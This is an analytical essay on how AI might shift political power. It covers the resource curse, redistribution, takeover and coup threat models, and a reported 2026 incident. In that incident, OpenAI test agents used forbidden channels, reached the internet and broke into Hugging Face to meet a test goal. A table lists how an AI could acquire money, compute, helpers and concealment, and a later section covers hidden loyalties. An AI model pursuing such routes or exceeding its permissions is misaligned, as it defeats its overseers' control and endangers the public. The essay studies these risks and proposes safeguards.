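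Oil money doesn't determine how rulers treat people. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries such as Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity lasts only as long as the threat of revolt, which AI surveillance and armed drones could remove. If they are right, AI would endanger people in a country like Oman even though oil did not harm them.

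Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is also weak. They point out that most people there are very poor although the country has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals. But minerals still in the ground don't give a government money that would let it ignore its citizens. The World Bank, which they quote, blames the poverty on conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

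Economists also disagree about how general the curse is. In 1995, Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries that relied heavily on exporting natural resources grew more slowly. Later critics pointed out that bad government could cause this dependence by making other industries fail. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took much more of the oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If so, who receives the money from AI matters a lot, as well as how much there is.

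Norway took control of its oil income without becoming a dictatorship. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its state fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that countries that were already fairly democratic generally avoided political damage from oil. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but they have always needed their citizens' labour. Norway still taxes workers, and it still needs people to staff its army and write its laws because oil can't do those jobs.

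### Votes, shares and taxes

Governments also support people who don't work. Democracies spend large sums on pensions and healthcare for retired people, who produce little that anyone can tax, largely because retired people vote. Unemployed people could vote for similar support. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and can strike if the government breaks its promises. Nobody has seen how well votes protect people when hardly anyone works.

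Owning shares in AI companies could replace some of the income people lose. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a government could pay a similar one from AI shares. Without such a scheme, few people would gain much, since the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares. But a dividend gives people less power than a job, because they have no labor to withhold if the payments stop.

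Redistribution would probably be affordable if AI made the economy much richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but workers' income falls to 20. A tax of about 22% on the owners' 180 would restore the workers' lost income, and the owners would still have 3.5 times as much as before.

Collecting the tax could be harder. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. Nobody earns a wage or sells anything, so taxes on wages and sales bring in nothing. A government could still tax the land and the robots, as many already tax houses. Drago and Laine worry more about competition between countries, because a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. International tax agreements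 could help, but they have the same weakness as a promise to wait.

The difficulty is therefore mainly political. Drago and Laine suggest treating a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies as a warning sign. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average OECD country. If it rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia does, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

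### How much depends on AGI

Racing can do harm without superintelligence, or even AGI. A company can rush out a model that is good enough to sell but still breaks into other people's systems. So someone who thinks AI will remain a normal technology has as much reason as anyone to worry about races.

The argument about bargaining power requires much more capable AI, because it works fully only if AI and robots can replace most human labour. Anyone who doubts that AGI would add much to output should therefore doubt this danger too. If people still had to do a few essential tasks, their work could become more valuable, and they could stop production by striking. But in the earlier example of an economy split between cognitive work, other work and capital, wages fell sharply before they rose, and people could lose a lot of political influence in the meantime.

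Conversely, people who expect explosive growth because factories will be able to build workers can't easily dismiss the danger, since both predictions rest on the same assumption. They have to explain why governments and companies would keep sharing the wealth.

Carvalho adds that AI could also overtake people because people become less skilled. In coding contests, one Google DeepMind system performed about as well as the median entrant, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A student who reads about these results may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the AI might beat 95% of the next generation without improving, and firms would then have more reason to use it. Fewer skilled people would also mean fewer teachers and role models.

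This could happen in some jobs, especially if firms stop training juniors, but there is little evidence that it would happen across the economy. People still study chess, and Carvalho himself notes that Go players improved by learning from the machines that beat them. But chess and Go players play mostly for enjoyment, and someone choosing a career has more reason to give up than they do.

A ruler who wanted only to stop depending on soldiers and police would need AI to replace far fewer people.

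## Could an AI, or a few people using it, take power despite these limits?

AI could add little to GDP and still help somebody seize a government, because a takeover requires control of only a few things, such as weapons, computer networks and the people who carry out orders. Some researchers worry that AI systems could take control to pursue goals their makers never intended, while others worry that small groups could use obedient AI to take control themselves. Many sceptics answer that a very clever machine can still lack the means to rule anybody.

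### Would the better planner win?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science. They doubt that it will be much better than people at strategies that take years to succeed, because these depend on what huge numbers of people will do, and beyond some point a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has worked out the possible replies, but a general or a chief executive can't work out every possible response to a decision.

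Barak and Edelman also think an AI that tried to take over would face people with AI of their own, rather than people working without it. Those people could use their AI to find security holes and watch for intruders. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. If most of AI's advantage lies in the engineering, the all-AI firm has little overall advantage over the other.

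They cite Swedish army test scores as evidence. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. These scores are weak evidence about machines, because a board has to choose among people, and few people combine exceptional test scores with the charm, stamina and experience the job requires.

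Their point about training is better, though it is partly out of date. An AI that learns by trial and error needs some of its attempts to succeed. If a task takes 50 steps and each has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 succeeds (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). Since 2022, companies have nevertheless built models that finish hacking tasks that take experts many hours. But a model can practise those tasks thousands of times on a computer that checks the results, which isn't possible for overthrowing a real government.

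A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI would need to find only one plan in which extra cleverness was decisive. It might not need a long plan. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and almost no knowledge of the Aztec empire, which fell two years later. He improvised, mostly by allying with the Aztecs' enemies. He had better weapons, but he would probably have lost without these tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox also killed much of the population.

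### Power that people can withhold

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can act only through the access it has. An AI that knows exactly how to rob a bank is no threat to the bank if it can't send messages or move money. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume a more capable system will inevitably be more powerful, so they focus on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from turning into power.

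*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that controlling AI with familiar engineering doesn't seem "particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. Each program would get only the permissions its job requires, somebody would monitor what it does, and a cut-off would stop it if it behaved strangely.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within ten years, thinks people will willingly give AI the access it would need to take power. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people went back to asking it questions afterward. The same month, the US Defense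 Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Most companies have adopted AI slowly, but the average company matters little for a takeover. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI developers, governments and armies. Developers matter most at first, because they already use their newest models for their own work and few regulations slow them down.

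The group also mocks the claim that superintelligence is too vague an idea to be useful. By the same reasoning, no machine could be "larger" than a person because it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is, even though a jumbo jet plainly is larger. This is a fair answer to that claim, but it doesn't affect the argument about access, because a superintelligent AI would still need that access to act.

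In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a companion page to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares too now concede that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But they deny that AI will therefore stop near the human level. In Yudkowsky's comparison of people with chimpanzees, our ancestors became more powerful without anyone having to give them access to anything.

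But no other animal could understand what people were doing, let alone organise to stop them. An AI would start out on computers owned by the people who might oppose it. The comparison with animals therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if AI becomes so much smarter than people that we can't recognise the danger in time, or if we recognise it and do nothing.

### An argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering us, even if greater intelligence gave them no advantage. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that the systems are only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that they want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it.

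His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He guesses that training the first human-level system, around 2036, would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

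Both inputs now look less reliable. If human-level AI arrives well before 2036, it will probably come from a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. The same amount would run only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the number of people who work at Google. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run a copy is also a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, and recent models often do a lot of computing before they answer. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as he assumed, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million.

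But a company could use more computing power than it used for one training run. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that an AI company could run one to ten billion copies of its AI by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That assumes AI will need no more calculations than a human brain does, and nobody knows whether that's true. Estimates of the AI population therefore range from the size of one large company's staff to more than the number of people on Earth.

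By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, one Nvidia H100 chip could run about 16 copies of an AI at Karnofsky's rate. The chip draws about 700 watts.

| Copies running at once | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 44 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 63,000 | 44 megawatts |
| 300 million | 19 million | 13 gigawatts |

A thousand copies would fit on eight ordinary AI servers. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a typical price in 2025, renting them would cost about $3,800 a day, or less than $4 per copy. A copy that could do skilled remote work could easily earn that. But 300 million copies would need as much electricity as about 13 large nuclear reactors produce, which would be too much to hide. Newer chips and better software would reduce these numbers, though probably not enough to change that.

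A large population doesn't automatically take control either. Soldiers outnumber generals but seldom overthrow them, because a soldier who rebels alone goes to prison. Copies of one AI model might act together more easily, since they would probably share the same goals. Karnofsky argues that even having many competing AI companies wouldn't protect us if all their systems sided with one another.

This assumption matters because if the systems people use for defence joined the revolt, Barak and Edelman's reassurance that we will have AI too would be worthless. But systems from different companies might have different goals, and some might report the others. A defender could improve the odds by using several unrelated models and never using copies of a model to guard it.

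### What a takeover would need

Suppose an AI did want power and began with nothing but an internet connection. The table lists what it would have to acquire.

| Need | How an AI might get it online | What makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Money | earn it through remote work or trading, or steal it | banks can reverse transfers, and rival traders have AI too |
| Computing power | rent it, break into servers, or misuse its owner's | it must first copy itself somewhere else or deceive its owner |
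| Human helpers | pay, persuade, deceive or blackmail them | helpers may fail or go to the police |
| Physical production | order goods and hire contractors | factories are slow, and some orders attract attention |
| Concealment | forge records and pose as a human customer | every purchase, break-in and helper is another chance of discovery |

Even a group with few allies can obtain money and human helpers online on a fairly large scale, as North Korea has shown. In February 2025, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. North Koreans also work remotely for American companies under false names. An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, kept their work laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States, and helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies. She went to prison in 2025. But North Korea also has territory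 and an army, and its victims can't switch it off.

AI systems trying to take power would also need computing power. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade human allies to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. If the company already ran millions of copies for customers, a high electricity bill wouldn't look suspicious. He thinks a world with very few AI systems might be even more dangerous than one with many, because a single escaped system would have little competition from other AI systems for money and server space.

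Physical production is harder to get online, especially if it has to work without people. In a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction from the other two. An AI would have to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after people were gone.

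That last requirement is a big obstacle today. If the people who run power stations and repair data centres died, the AI would soon stop working. Robots could change this. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots still can't do most maintenance work, so an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to wait until they can.

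Taking power requires less than causing human extinction. Rulers normally keep their subjects alive and working, and an AI could do the same. It could threaten people with a cyberattack or a weapon and demand that they keep supplying electricity. Karnofsky expects that AI systems with a secure base could, like some small countries, build up enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack the base. Until then, they would depend on secrecy, which could fail at any stage.

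### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents took some of the early steps by accident. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, got onto the internet through flaws in shared infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this.

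OpenAI's agents secretly wrote to one another on message boards. One agent wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face to meet the goal of a test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026).

This supports Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems could coordinate with one another without human instructions, but it doesn't show that they want to rule anyone. Barak and Edelman argued that an AI trained on short tasks would keep to short-term goals, and the agents were pursuing a short-term goal, a better test result. But what they did would have been a serious crime if people had done it.

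The agents gained internet access, a way to coordinate and entry to another company's network. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), they did not copy themselves off OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still shut them down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst, who would call an AI rogue only if it had escaped its servers and was acting to evade human control. By that definition, the agents misbehaved but did not go rogue. Reuters used the term more loosely when it wrote that the agent "went rogue".

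Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Scientific American reports that the company's own AI was essential to detecting and investigating the breach. This is the kind of defence Barak and Edelman had in mind. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents were responsible until five days later, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. An AI that was trying to stay hidden might have been much harder to find.

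Experts disagree about what went wrong. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that companies had run similar ones for years. He thinks the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Daniel Alabi, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, puts more blame on OpenAI. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that the company relied on a single judgement of the model's intentions at the start, when it should have reassessed the risk as the agents gained new tools and abilities.

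Both explanations are probably right. A gap in a test environment does no harm while models are too weak to use it, so engineers can leave it there for years without noticing. Better models can then use it to break in. Two other AI labs have since disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, according to 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem but says that none of these incidents has done significant damage.

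The incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Separating networks, blocking internet access and reading the agents' messages are ordinary security measures, and none requires an AI with good values. But OpenAI had plenty of money, expertise and reasons to get this right, and another of its research models still found a way onto the internet in September. Controlling AI may not need a scientific breakthrough, but it is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. It will get harder still if companies give AI more of the work of checking and securing their own systems.

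### A coup with fewer accomplices

A human conspirator starts with many of the things an AI would have to steal. A president has an army and an AI company's chief executive has data centres, but both still need other people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out but hadn't done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

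Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this limit. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials wouldn't need to win anyone's loyalty, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. A coup requires AI to replace only the people who could stop it, while the loss of bargaining power that Drago and Laine fear could take decades and affect everyone.

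A plot with fewer accomplices is also easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance falls to 14%.

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks. An elected leader might not need robots, since AI that replaced reluctant civil servants, watched opponents and looked for gaps in the constitution could be enough.

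The way an army buys robot soldiers could create the risk of a coup without anyone planning one. Forethought describes a scenario in which tension with a rival leads generals to buy the robots in a hurry. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

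AI could also be secretly loyal to somebody. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do his company's research to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and some of them might control weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears, which shows that the basic idea works. It is much less clear that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of retraining and outside testing.

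Solving the problem of giving AI the right goals would not prevent any of this, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is what a plotter needs. Developers could instead train AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Such a system might be safer than a human army, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision. A single flaw or hidden instruction could make every robot obey a plotter at once, whereas in Seoul each officer had to decide whether to obey.

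The coup argument depends on AI far beyond today's, as Forethought says, and on armies that trust such AI with weapons. Plotters would also take a great risk. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people left to keep it in check. If the AI's goals were not quite what they thought, it could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter the more careful plotters.

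Competition between AI companies is another safeguard. If rivals have similar systems, nobody has exclusive access to the best AI for hacking or strategy, and AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. But Yoon's attempt was over in six hours, so a lead of a few months could be plenty for a successful coup, particularly if AI research had sped up by then.

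Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. It recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. But buying from three suppliers might not be enough. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a third of a robot army could be far more than that. Governments would therefore also need forces that could respond quickly and didn't depend on the same model or commander.

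Defending against one kind of takeover can make the other more likely. The simplest way to keep dangerous AI from escaping is to let very few people build or use it, but their exclusive access would make a coup easier. Forethought recommends against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems. But each extra group with access is another place where a model could be stolen or escape.

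Some protections help against both an AI seizing power and people using one to do so. Outside auditors who check an AI for hidden loyalties might also find goals that nobody intended. Records that neither an AI nor a chief executive can alter would make it harder for either to misuse a company's computers. Most security teams now protect a company from outsiders and careless staff, and they report to the executives. Forethought wants security that would hold even against those executives. They would have to agree to limits on their own power, or a government would have to impose them.
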